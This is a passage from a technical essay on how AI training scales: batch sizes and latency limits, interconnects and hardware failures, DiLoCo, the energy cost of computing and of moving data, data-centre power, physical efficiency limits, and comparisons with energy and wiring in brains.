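For a run on 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 28 million tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same exponent with a constant of 22.91, which gives 36 million. Both figures are long extrapolations from networks with at most 1.2 billion parameters.

A 2024 paper on DeepSeek's early language models found even faster growth, as compute^0.33, though many of those models trained on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The next table shows how much the growth rule affects the shortest possible training time, which is proportional to the number of steps times the number of layers. The exponents in the table assume that the amount of text grows in proportion to N and depth grows as N^0.27.

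| Growth of batch size | Batch for 10 times the parameters | Shortest training time grows as | Utilization falls from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | N^1.27 | below 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| compute^(1/6), the baseline | 2.2 times | N^0.94 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| tokens^0.47, Zhang and colleagues | 3.0 times | N^0.80 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| compute^0.33, DeepSeek | 4.5 times | N^0.62 | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

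The differences in the last column are so large because larger batches allow larger runs, which can then use still larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the estimate of 3 × 10³³ FLOP rather optimistic. With the DeepSeek rule, their simplified formula gives a latency ceiling as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world does in a year.

The shortest possible training time grows faster than the number of parameters if batches stop growing, but more slowly if batches grow at any of the three rates that researchers have proposed.

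Some evidence suggests that batches do stop growing. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of the OLMo language models from different points in training. They trained each for another 2 billion tokens with various batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. This critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The curve was similar for the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

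A plateau in the critical batch size during a run may be consistent with the growth that Zhang and colleagues found. Their figure is for a whole run, and a longer run spends a larger share of its steps on the plateau, so its average critical batch size is higher. But the average can't rise above the plateau. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether their curve is consistent with growth near the square root of the number of tokens. They also found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, which casts doubt on the theory behind the baseline rule.

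Their measurements also suggest starting with small batches and doubling their size as the critical batch size rises. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 43% fewer steps and reached a slightly lower loss.

The critical batch size also depends on the *optimizer*, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The usual optimizer, AdamW, scales the change for each weight separately, while newer ones such as Muon and SOAP treat each table of weights as a whole. Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia compared all three in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), on networks with up to 72 billion total and 8 billion active parameters. Muon and SOAP trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, whereas AdamW's results got worse.

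This goes well beyond the baseline assumption. The rule Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use gives a batch of about 27 million tokens for a dense network at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A batch of 100 million tokens would raise the limit in their simplified formula about 14-fold, if nothing else changed. Large batches may be easier to use in sparse networks, since each expert processes only some of the tokens. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, each expert gets about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. According to Khona and colleagues, large batches therefore strain the shared parts of the network rather than the experts.

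These optimizers need a whole table of weights in one place, so GPUs must exchange extra messages when a table is spread over several of them, and SOAP takes much more memory than AdamW. Their settings also have to change with the batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tested more than 200 rules for adapting the settings of a Muon–AdamW combination to a larger batch. None worked well for both a language model and an image classifier, so developers may need new experiments at each new scale.

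### Faster links

The baseline estimate is for groups of eight GPUs, with fast links inside each group and slower ones between groups. Racks such as the GB300 NVL72 extend the fast links to 72 GPUs, which lets developers use tensor parallelism across more GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with fast links between all GPUs in a cluster of any size, but did not simulate a 72-GPU rack. With fast links throughout the cluster, utilization fell at 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸, so for racks of 72 H100s it should fall somewhere between those two values.

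Cutting all delays to a tenth while keeping the slow links had less effect, giving 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Combining the shorter delays with faster links gave 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Making the links infinitely fast raised this only to 9 × 10³¹ FLOP, because the remaining delays then set the limit. Bandwidth has improved much more than latency so far, and Epoch AI reports that latency has improved the least of all the relevant measures of GPU performance since 2017.

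### What happens in real runs

All these limits come from calculations, since a direct test would take millions of GPUs. The program's estimates are too favourable because it leaves out several things that slow down real runs. It assumes that GPUs never fail, that every expert gets the same number of tokens and that most communication can happen during the arithmetic. It also ignores the data that attention moves, which can matter when each piece of a batch is much shorter than the text it belongs to.

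*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B trained at 43% utilization on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384, with the same number of tokens per batch. Doubling the number of GPUs at this scale therefore almost doubled the speed. If bandwidth had been the bottleneck and utilization had fallen as GPUs^(−1/3), it would have dropped to 34%. Latency was even further from limiting speed. A run on 15 trillion tokens with 17 million tokens per batch takes about 900,000 steps, so each step can last nearly 9 seconds if the run takes 90 days. Latency in a 100-layer network sets a minimum of only 3.6 milliseconds per step.

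Other groups get less out of their hardware. The figures for the Apertus run work out to 210 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or about a fifth of the chips' 16-bit peak. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) found that adding GPUs soon brought smaller and smaller gains per GPU-hour and per unit of power, even when the work was divided well.

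Failures also become more frequent as the cluster grows. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on its 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster 100 times as large would be interrupted about every two minutes. It would have to keep training without the failed machines, because restarting the whole run each time would leave no time for training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures in clusters of a million GPUs to be difficult but probably manageable.

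Data movement can dominate the training of recommendation models, which predict what a customer might buy or watch. Most of their parameters are in huge tables with an entry for each product or user, and the processors spend much of their time looking up entries and exchanging them. In *NestPipe*, Jiang, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured this on clusters at the Chinese retailer JD.com. As the number of processors grew from 128 to 1,536, lookups rose from 24% to 50% of training time, and communication rose from 9% to 21%.

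They solved this by preparing the next batches during the current one and exchanging data during the arithmetic. This made training up to three times as fast, with a scaling efficiency of 94%, where 100% would mean that speed grows in proportion to the number of processors. Language models do much more arithmetic for each number they move, so these figures don't apply to them. But the result shows that a growing volume of messages slows training only when the processors have to wait for the messages.

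### Synchronizing less often

In ordinary data parallelism, the copies of the network exchange gradients at every step. A method called DiLoCo lets each copy train by itself for, say, 30 steps, then averages the copies' changes. A second optimizer applies this average to a shared network, which all the copies use as their new starting point. The copies can therefore be in different data centres with slow connections between them.

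In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested DiLoCo on networks with 35 million to 10 billion parameters. For the largest network, the loss was 2.090 with ordinary training, 2.086 with two copies under DiLoCo and 2.096 with four, while communication fell more than a hundredfold. Using four copies instead of ordinary training raised the loss more in small networks, by 2.0% at 35 million parameters compared with 0.3% at 10 billion.

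The bandwidth savings should be large for bigger networks, but so far they have only been simulated. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B needs 126.5 gigabits per second between sites to keep the GPUs busy half the time. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduces this to 2 gigabits per second. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts network with 671 billion parameters, it reduces the required bandwidth from 323.8 to 4.3 gigabits per second.

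DiLoCo can raise the latency ceiling indirectly by making larger batches useful, but it doesn't remove the ceiling, because each copy still has to go through all its layers and steps in sequence. Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size grew as N^0.28 with ordinary training and as N^0.44 to N^0.51 with DiLoCo. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the network, training a network with ten times the parameters takes about 5.2 times as many steps with ordinary training, but only 3.3 times as many with two copies under DiLoCo. Nobody has published a test of these exponents anywhere near the size of a frontier model.

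### Where current runs stand

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is one of the largest with a public estimate. Utilization starts to fall at 40 times that size, according to the baseline estimate, and latency rules out runs more than about 40,000 times as large. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, frontier runs will reach the first threshold around the end of 2027 and the second in the early 2030s. Leading companies rarely disclose the training compute of their commercial models, so larger runs may already have taken place in 2026.

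The lower figure is close enough to matter to companies planning data centres now, but it is based on 2022 hardware and slowly growing batches, assumptions that are already out of date. Cost may limit training runs well before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, a twentieth of the latency ceiling, would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 GPU rental prices.

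## Energy per operation and total power

A training run's energy comes from arithmetic, from moving data and from the power that chips draw whether or not they are working. Cooling and other equipment multiply the total:

energy = (operations × joules per operation + bits moved × joules per bit + idle power × time) × overhead

A joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second. In *TokenJoule*, Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) use the sum inside the brackets to predict how much energy GPUs need for language models. They count the operations and the bytes moved at each level of memory, multiply each count by the energy per operation or byte, and add the idle power. For 27 training runs on two to eight Nvidia A100s, the predictions were off by 3% on average.

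The energy used for arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of operations. The energy used to move data does too, as long as the chip does the same number of operations per byte moved. Idle energy grows faster than the number of operations if utilization falls as the number of GPUs rises.

### The price of an operation and of a byte

The standard comparison of the energy used by arithmetic and memory comes from Horowitz's *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (2014). On the chips he described, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and adding two took 0.9. Reading 64 bits from main memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, so fetching one 32-bit number took 140 to 280 times as much energy as a multiply-add. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) concluded that a specialized circuit that does arithmetic 10 to 1,000 times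 more efficiently saves that much energy overall only if the memory is mostly idle.

Karfakis and colleagues list more recent figures from tests on the A100, and *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) lists two from tests on the H100.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP in a matrix multiplication | 0.70 pJ | 0.52 pJ |
| One 16-bit FLOP outside the matrix circuits | 13 pJ | |
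| One byte from shared memory | 13 pJ | |
| One byte from the L2 cache | 38 pJ | |
| One byte from main memory | 105 pJ | 93 pJ |
| One byte over a link to another GPU | 64 pJ | |

On the H100, a 16-bit multiply-add takes about 1 picojoule, and reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes 187 picojoules. Both use much less energy than in 2014, partly because the numbers have fewer bits, but the memory read still takes about 180 times as much energy as the multiply-add.

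Moving data still takes a lot of energy, partly because a chip has to charge a wire to send a bit. Charging the wire takes ½ × capacitance × voltage² of energy. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the capacitance at about 2 picofarads per centimetre and found that it barely changed between 2007 and 2022, while transistors kept shrinking. At 0.7 volts, a 1-centimetre wire takes about 0.5 picojoules per bit and a 2-centimetre wire takes about 1 picojoule. The energy grows linearly with distance, so Dettmers's claim that data movement scales with the square of distance doesn't hold for energy either.

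Reusing data reduces the cost per operation. When an H100 reads a weight once and applies it to several tokens, the tokens share the 187 picojoules:

| Tokens sharing each read | Arithmetic per token | Reading per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 pJ | 187 pJ | 188 pJ |
| 32 | 1.04 pJ | 5.8 pJ | 6.9 pJ |
| 512 | 1.04 pJ | 0.37 pJ | 1.4 pJ |
| 4,096 | 1.04 pJ | 0.05 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

Nearly all this energy goes to memory when a model generates text for one user, and to arithmetic when it trains in large batches. The table leaves out the caches, which account for most of the data movement in a large matrix multiplication. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy used by such a multiplication on a B200, with matrices 8,192 wide and 8-bit numbers. Data movement took 17.9% of the energy: 8.0% for reading the L2 cache, 3.8% for main memory, 3.1% for transfers between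 the chip's two halves and 3.0% for delivery to the core groups.

All of this data movement happened during the arithmetic, so it seemed to add no time. But a B200 is limited to 1,000 watts, and large matrix multiplications reach that limit. The chip then lowers its clock rate, and the time for a job is roughly its energy divided by 1,000 watts. Liu and colleagues rewrote the multiplication to move less data. Their version took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best one in Nvidia's library, but used 5.6% less energy and finished 5.2% sooner.

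### Idle power, messages and cooling

*The 1/W Law* (2026) fits a power curve to measurements of an H100 running a language model and estimates that the chip draws 300 watts at idle and 600 under load. Suppose a chip draws 600 watts at 40% utilization, and that the part above 300 watts rises in proportion to the work. Each 16-bit FLOP then takes about 1.5 picojoules. Halving utilization to 20% lowers the power to 450 watts but raises the energy per FLOP to 2.3 picojoules, about 50% more.

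Energy can grow faster than the number of operations when the links between GPUs are the bottleneck. In that case, utilization halves for every eightfold increase in GPUs on the same job. The energy used for arithmetic stays the same, but the energy used while idling doubles.

Sending data between GPUs takes little energy compared with the arithmetic. When the 80-billion-parameter example network is split over 4,096 GPUs, the GPUs send about 123 trillion numbers per training step. At 2 bytes per number and 64 picojoules per byte, that takes 16 kilojoules. The arithmetic for the step takes 1,300 kilojoules on A100s, so communication adds about 1%. The 64-picojoule figure excludes switches and long cables, but even at ten times the energy per byte, communication would add only 12%. With ten times the parameters and a hundred times the GPUs, each GPU would do about a fifth as much work per step,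 and the data sent per operation would rise about 1.7-fold.

Cooling raises total power by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the network. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes this factor is about 1.2 at peak for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others.

### A run of 10²⁶ FLOP

A B200 runs half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit, so the 8-bit speed that Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured implies about 1,925 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit. In a run at 40% utilization, each chip does about 770 trillion useful FLOP/s.

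1. The run takes 10²⁶ / (7.7 × 10¹⁴) = 1.3 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 36 million GPU-hours.
2. At 1,000 watts per chip, the chips use 36 gigawatt-hours.
3. Multiplying by 2.1 for the rest of the data centre, as Morrison and colleagues do, gives 76 gigawatt-hours.
4. If the run lasts three months, it needs about 16,700 chips and an average of 35 megawatts.

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 works out to 62 gigawatt-hours per 10²⁶ FLOP, so the result is plausible, though it may be somewhat high because a chip at 40% utilization probably draws less than its maximum power.

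A dense network that follows the Chinchilla rule has about 900 billion parameters at this budget. With ten times the parameters, the energy depends on whether the amount of text grows too:

| | Original run | 10 times the parameters, same text | 10 times the parameters and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| B200s for three months | 16,700 | 167,000 | 1.7 million |
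| Energy | 76 GWh | 760 GWh | 7,600 GWh |
| Average power | 35 MW | 350 MW | 3.5 GW |

The last column assumes that utilization stays at 40%. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline estimate, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP is still too small for GPUs to lose a fifth of their utilization. If they did lose that much, and they drew half as much power idle as working, the energy would rise by another 12%. The exponent k of energy in parameters would then be 2.05 instead of 2. Almost all of the growth in energy comes from the number of operations rather than the energy per operation.

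Power also depends on how long the run lasts. Spreading the largest run over six months would halve its power to about 1.75 gigawatts without reducing the total energy it uses.

Electricity has so far been a small part of the cost of compute. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000 in 2023, compared with $30,000 for the chip. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the original run would use $7.6 million of electricity and the largest run $760 million. Delivering gigawatts to one place is a separate problem.

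### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI ranks data centres by the power they can supply to computing equipment, excluding cooling. As of November 2026, the largest are the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic (about 1,037 megawatts), Colossus 2 (946) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824). For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures are estimates of capacity, and the actual draw may be lower. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

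The largest planned site on the list is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.263 gigawatts expected in 2028. It would need about 2.7 gigawatts including cooling. The largest run in the table would need 3.5 gigawatts, so a developer would have to split it between sites or make it longer.

The number of operations a site gets from a megawatt depends heavily on its chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) lists Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, at 170 megawatts, with computing capacity equal to the peak speed of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts that capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Horinger needs about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, 2.7 times as much as Colossus 2, which needs about 790. Most of Horinger's chips are Ascend 910Cs, which Huawei designs.

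At 40% utilization, all of Colossus 2 could do about 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, which is 37 times the original run and about seven times the estimate for Grok 4. However, a company may split a site between several training runs and serving users. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Operations per joule

Ho and colleagues report that the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. GPUs improved at about the slower rate in the 15 years to 2023. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have roughly kept to that rate, with peak 16-bit operations per joule doubling about every three years. The figure rose from 0.78 trillion on the A100, announced in 2020, to 1.4 trillion on the H100 and about 1.9 trillion on the B200, announced in 2024.

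Training compute has grown much faster than the energy efficiency of hardware. If compute grows fivefold a year and operations per joule double every 2.7 years, the energy for a leading training run grows almost fourfold a year.

Developers can also save energy without more efficient circuits. When a GPU's memory is too small to keep all the intermediate results of the forward pass, it recomputes some of them during the backward pass. Karfakis and colleagues modelled a 70-billion-parameter network training on 64 A100s. Doubling each chip's memory would cut the energy by 28%, but only if the developer used the extra memory to avoid this recomputation and split the layers over fewer GPUs.

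### The thermodynamic floor

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit has a minimum energy cost:

energy per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (unrelated to the exponent k), and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room, the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules because they leave out the factor ln 2, but their other uncertainties are far larger.

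The bound follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has only one possible state after the chip resets it to 0. This reduces the disorder inside the bit, so the disorder of the surroundings must increase by at least as much, which happens when the chip gives off heat.

At its peak speed and full power, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit FLOP, enough to erase 250 million bits at the thermodynamic minimum. A useful multiplication needs to erase far fewer bits than that, so thermodynamics allows much lower energy per operation.

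The bound also applies only to operations that destroy information. A *reversible* computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, and in principle could use less energy than Landauer's minimum for an ordinary chip. The essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that reversible circuits are slower, larger and more sensitive to noise, and that engineers haven't solved the problem of synchronizing them. A chip can therefore use far more energy than the thermodynamic limit and still be hard to improve without making it worse in other ways.

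### The practical floor

Ho and colleagues estimate how far ordinary digital chips can improve. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × capacitance per metre × length × voltage²

A transistor that held its state with only the Landauer minimum energy would constantly flip at random. Reliable operation takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy, and Ho and colleagues use a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They start from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each operation. Since a real chip also needs control circuits, their upper figure is 3,000. They assume at least one wire per switch, with an average length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

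They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The typical result was a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. Without the wires, the limit would have been about 1.9 × 10¹⁶, roughly four times higher. A 16-bit multiplication needs roughly 16 times the circuitry of a 4-bit one, so the limit at 16 bits is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency.

The estimate has a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement over the H100 could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. It is also optimistic about data movement, because it includes only short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the long ones to memory. Efficiency could stop improving much sooner for jobs that read a lot of data.

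The B200 already achieves part of the 207-fold improvement, leaving about 150-fold. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would reach the limit in about 20 years. Under the N² law, a 150-fold improvement allows a network about 12 times as large for the same energy.

The estimated limit applies to one kind of hardware, and a different kind could exceed it. The estimate doesn't cover reversible, optical or analog chips, or chips that compute inside their memory.

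### Brain-like and analog chips

*Neuromorphic* chips copy some features of the brain. They store weights next to the units that use them, and many send signals only when a unit has new output, so inactive units use little energy. Intel's Hala Point system, from 2024, combines 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. It has 1.15 billion units and 128 billion connections and draws at most 2,600 watts.

Intel reported more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for Hala Point, about four times the 3.9 trillion calculated from the B200's measured 8-bit speed and its power limit. But Intel's figure comes from feeding random noise to a test network with nine tenths of its connections removed and only about a tenth of its units active. An ordinary dense language model would give the chips far fewer operations to skip.

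In 2025, a language model with 370 million parameters and a design that avoids ordinary matrix multiplication ran on the neuromorphic chip Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it used about half the energy of comparable transformers on a small GPU and was up to three times as fast. That gain is much smaller than people often claim for neuromorphic hardware, and a small GPU generating text for one user is a weak baseline because it spends most of its energy on memory access.

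Analog chips that multiply inside their memory have shown similar gains. In 2023, IBM reported up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule for a chip with 35 million memory cells, about three times the B200's figure. IBM needed five chips and more than 140 million cells to run a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights, with slightly lower accuracy than the digital version. At the same number of weights per chip, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need about 180,000 chips.

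It is unknown whether these advantages hold for frontier models, which are thousands of times larger than the networks in these tests. A network spread over many chips uses energy to send values between them, and small tests don't measure that energy.

Training would benefit less from this hardware than text generation would. If computing in memory removed all the data movement that Liu and colleagues measured, a large matrix multiplication would still use 82% as much energy as before, so any larger saving would have to come from cheaper arithmetic. The IBM and Loihi 2 networks were also trained before being loaded onto the chips. Training on an analog chip would require rewriting its cells repeatedly, and in the type of memory IBM used, each write takes much more energy than a read and adds wear to the cell.

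## How time, wiring and energy scale in brains

Brains are the other large networks whose resource use researchers have measured over a wide range of sizes. A neuron sends *spikes*, brief electrical pulses, along a thin fibre called an *axon*. The axon branches and meets other neurons at *synapses*, where a spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Very roughly, neurons correspond to the units in an artificial network and synapses to its parameters.

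### Energy per neuron

Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared the brain energy use of three rodent and three primate species. She multiplied each species' brain mass by the amount of glucose, the brain's main fuel, that each gram uses, which earlier studies had measured in awake animals. To count neurons, she and her colleagues had dissolved brains into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples and used a stain to identify which nuclei came from neurons.

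| Species | Neurons | Glucose use (micromoles per minute) | Use per billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 0.37 | 5.2 |
| Rat | 200 million | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| Squirrel | 472 million | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 31 | 4.9 |
| Baboon | 10.9 billion | 65 | 6.0 |
| Human | 86 billion | 468 | 5.4 |

From mouse to human, the number of neurons grows about 1,200-fold and the brain's energy use grows by nearly the same factor. Energy use scales as size to the power k, where k is 0.99 if size is measured in neurons and 0.87 if it is measured in brain mass, because the larger brains in the sample have fewer neurons per gram. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. Compute also grows linearly with the number of units in an artificial layer if each unit has a fixed number of connections.

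In *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* (2007), Karbowski found a similar exponent of 0.86 for energy against brain volume, but concluded that each neuron uses more energy in a larger brain. He had assumed that neuron density falls with brain size at the same rate in all mammals. Herculano-Houzel's counts show instead that it falls steeply in rodents but only slightly in primates. Karbowski's review *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (2014) also treats energy use and neuron density as proportional.

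The evidence for a fixed energy budget per neuron is limited. It would be easy to miss a moderate trend with only six species, and oxygen use per neuron varied 1.8-fold across the four species with data. The whole-brain average also combines two different groups of neurons. A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses about 17 times as much energy as one in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back. The average stays constant only because the two groups usually grow together across species.

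Estimating a brain's energy use from a single average per neuron can give the wrong answer, as it does for elephants. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, nearly all of them in the cerebellum and only about 6 billion in the cortex. The whole-brain average per neuron implies that this brain uses about 1,500 kilocalories a day. Separate averages for the cortex and cerebellum give only about 300, plus the needs of the rest of the brain. Energy use also varies within the human brain. *The human brain's energy puzzle* (Dolan, 2023) reports on a study in which regions involved in memory and reasoning needed significantly more energy than others.

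### How energy limits firing

A spike lets charged atoms flow through the neuron's membrane, and pumps then move them back. The pumps run on ATP, a molecule that cells break down for energy. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated the energy budget of a rat's grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' bodies and most of their synapses. According to the review *Synapses*, they assumed an average of 4 spikes per second and attributed 47% of the energy to spikes, 34% to the currents that spikes cause in receiving neurons and 13% to keeping inactive cells charged.

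Older energy budgets based the cost of a spike on the squid giant axon, which wastes energy because ions flow in both directions at once. Mammalian neurons waste much less. *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* recalculated the budget with measurements from mice and found that the same energy would support 6.8 spikes per second instead of 4. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* agrees that the older budgets overestimated the cost of spikes, but adds that they may have underestimated the cost of recycling materials at synapses.

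For the human cortex, Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, arrived at a much lower rate:

1. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute.
2. About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, powers the ion pumps.
3. Keeping inactive neurons and their support cells charged takes 1.3 × 10²¹, which leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
4. Each spike takes about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules, including its effects at thousands of synapses.
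5. Divided among 19 billion neurons, that pays for 9.3 spikes per neuron per minute, or 0.16 per second.

If a neuron needs to fire 50 times per second to send a strong signal, an average rate of 0.16 spikes per second allows only one neuron in 312 to do so at any moment. With assumptions that all lower the energy used per spike, the average rises to 0.94 spikes per second. Reducing the squid-based energy estimates in line with the mouse measurements raises the average from 0.16 to only about 0.22, because more than half the energy for a spike is used at the synapses.

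Other methods give higher rates. In 2008, Samuel Wang and colleagues estimated from axon sizes that the cortex could support an average of about 7 spikes per second. The limit is uncertain, but every estimate is far below the roughly 100 spikes per second that a single busy neuron can reach. By Lennie's estimate, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

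Lennie also explains how a larger brain can have neurons that need more energy to spike and stay charged without using more energy per neuron. Human cortical neurons have longer axons and more synapses than those of rats, so a spike takes 3.3 times as much energy, and keeping a neuron charged takes 2.6 times as much. Yet the human cortex uses only a third as much glucose per gram. He concludes that far fewer neurons are active at once in the human cortex. Sparse activity saves energy for the same reason that a mixture of experts saves operations, although an inactive neuron still needs energy to stay charged.

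### Sending signals costs more than combining them

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, distinguish the energy the cortex uses for computation (combining a neuron's inputs) from the energy it uses for communication (sending the results to other neurons). The abstract of an earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication.

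*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses Herculano-Houzel's glucose data to calculate that the human brain has 9.6 watts of usable power, of which the cortex uses 4.4. Both figures are much smaller than the 20 watts often quoted for the brain, partly because cells lose more than half of glucose's energy when they convert it to ATP.

The ratio of 35 depends on how computation is separated from communication, and other energy budgets don't separate them. Still, computer chips have a similar imbalance, with fetching a weight from memory taking much more energy than using it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes to reduce this imbalance in artificial networks by copying dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals. Each branch would do some of the computation, so fewer signals would have to travel between units.

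The brain's signals use little energy in absolute terms. Lennie's figures imply about 140,000 ATP molecules, or roughly 0.013 picojoules, for the current that one successful synaptic signal causes. An H100 uses about 1 picojoule for a multiply-add, about 80 times as much, not counting the memory read. The comparison is loose, because a synaptic signal is not a 16-bit multiplication and the figure leaves out most of the energy used by the spike that triggers it.

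### Why brains can't connect everything

If each of 86 billion neurons connected to every other, the brain would need 86 billion × 86 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10²¹ connections. The human cortex has about 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre. At that density, with one synapse per connection, the brain would fill a cube 22 metres wide, and it would have to be even larger because its axons would be much longer. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, a typical human synapse uses about 7,000 glucose molecules per second. At that rate, the fully connected brain would use 240 megawatts, 12 million times what a real brain uses.

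A biological neuron connects to only a tiny share of the others. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) estimates that a neuron in the human cortex has at least 30,000 synapses. A connected pair usually shares about four synapses, so each neuron connects to some 7,500 others, or one in every two million in the cortex.

Most of these connections are short, which limits how much wiring the brain needs. By Lennie's figures, an average neuron has about 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter and makes 17,500 synapses, fewer than in the other estimate. This works out to about one synapse for every 6 micrometres of axon. A single fibre running the length of a human brain, about 150 millimetres, would be longer than all of the neuron's axon within the grey matter.

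Routes between neurons can be short even when each neuron has few connections. If a neuron's 7,500 contacts each reached 7,500 different neurons, a signal could reach 56 million neurons in two steps and more neurons than the cortex contains in three. Neighbours share many of their contacts, so purely local wiring would reach far fewer, but a small number of long-distance axons provide shortcuts. *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI could borrow from biology, describes the result as a small-world network, in which two distant neurons are very unlikely to connect directly but are only a few connections apart.

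Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, calculated that the share of neurons each neuron reaches falls as the volume of grey matter to the power −1/3. In a cortex with 1,000 times the grey matter, each neuron therefore reaches a tenth of the share. In the same analysis, the longest route between neurons stays at about two steps.

### The growth of white matter

Long-distance axons run mostly through the *white matter* beneath the cortex, which gets its colour from myelin, a fatty insulation around the fibres. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compared 59 mammal species and found:

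white matter volume ∝ (grey matter volume)^1.23

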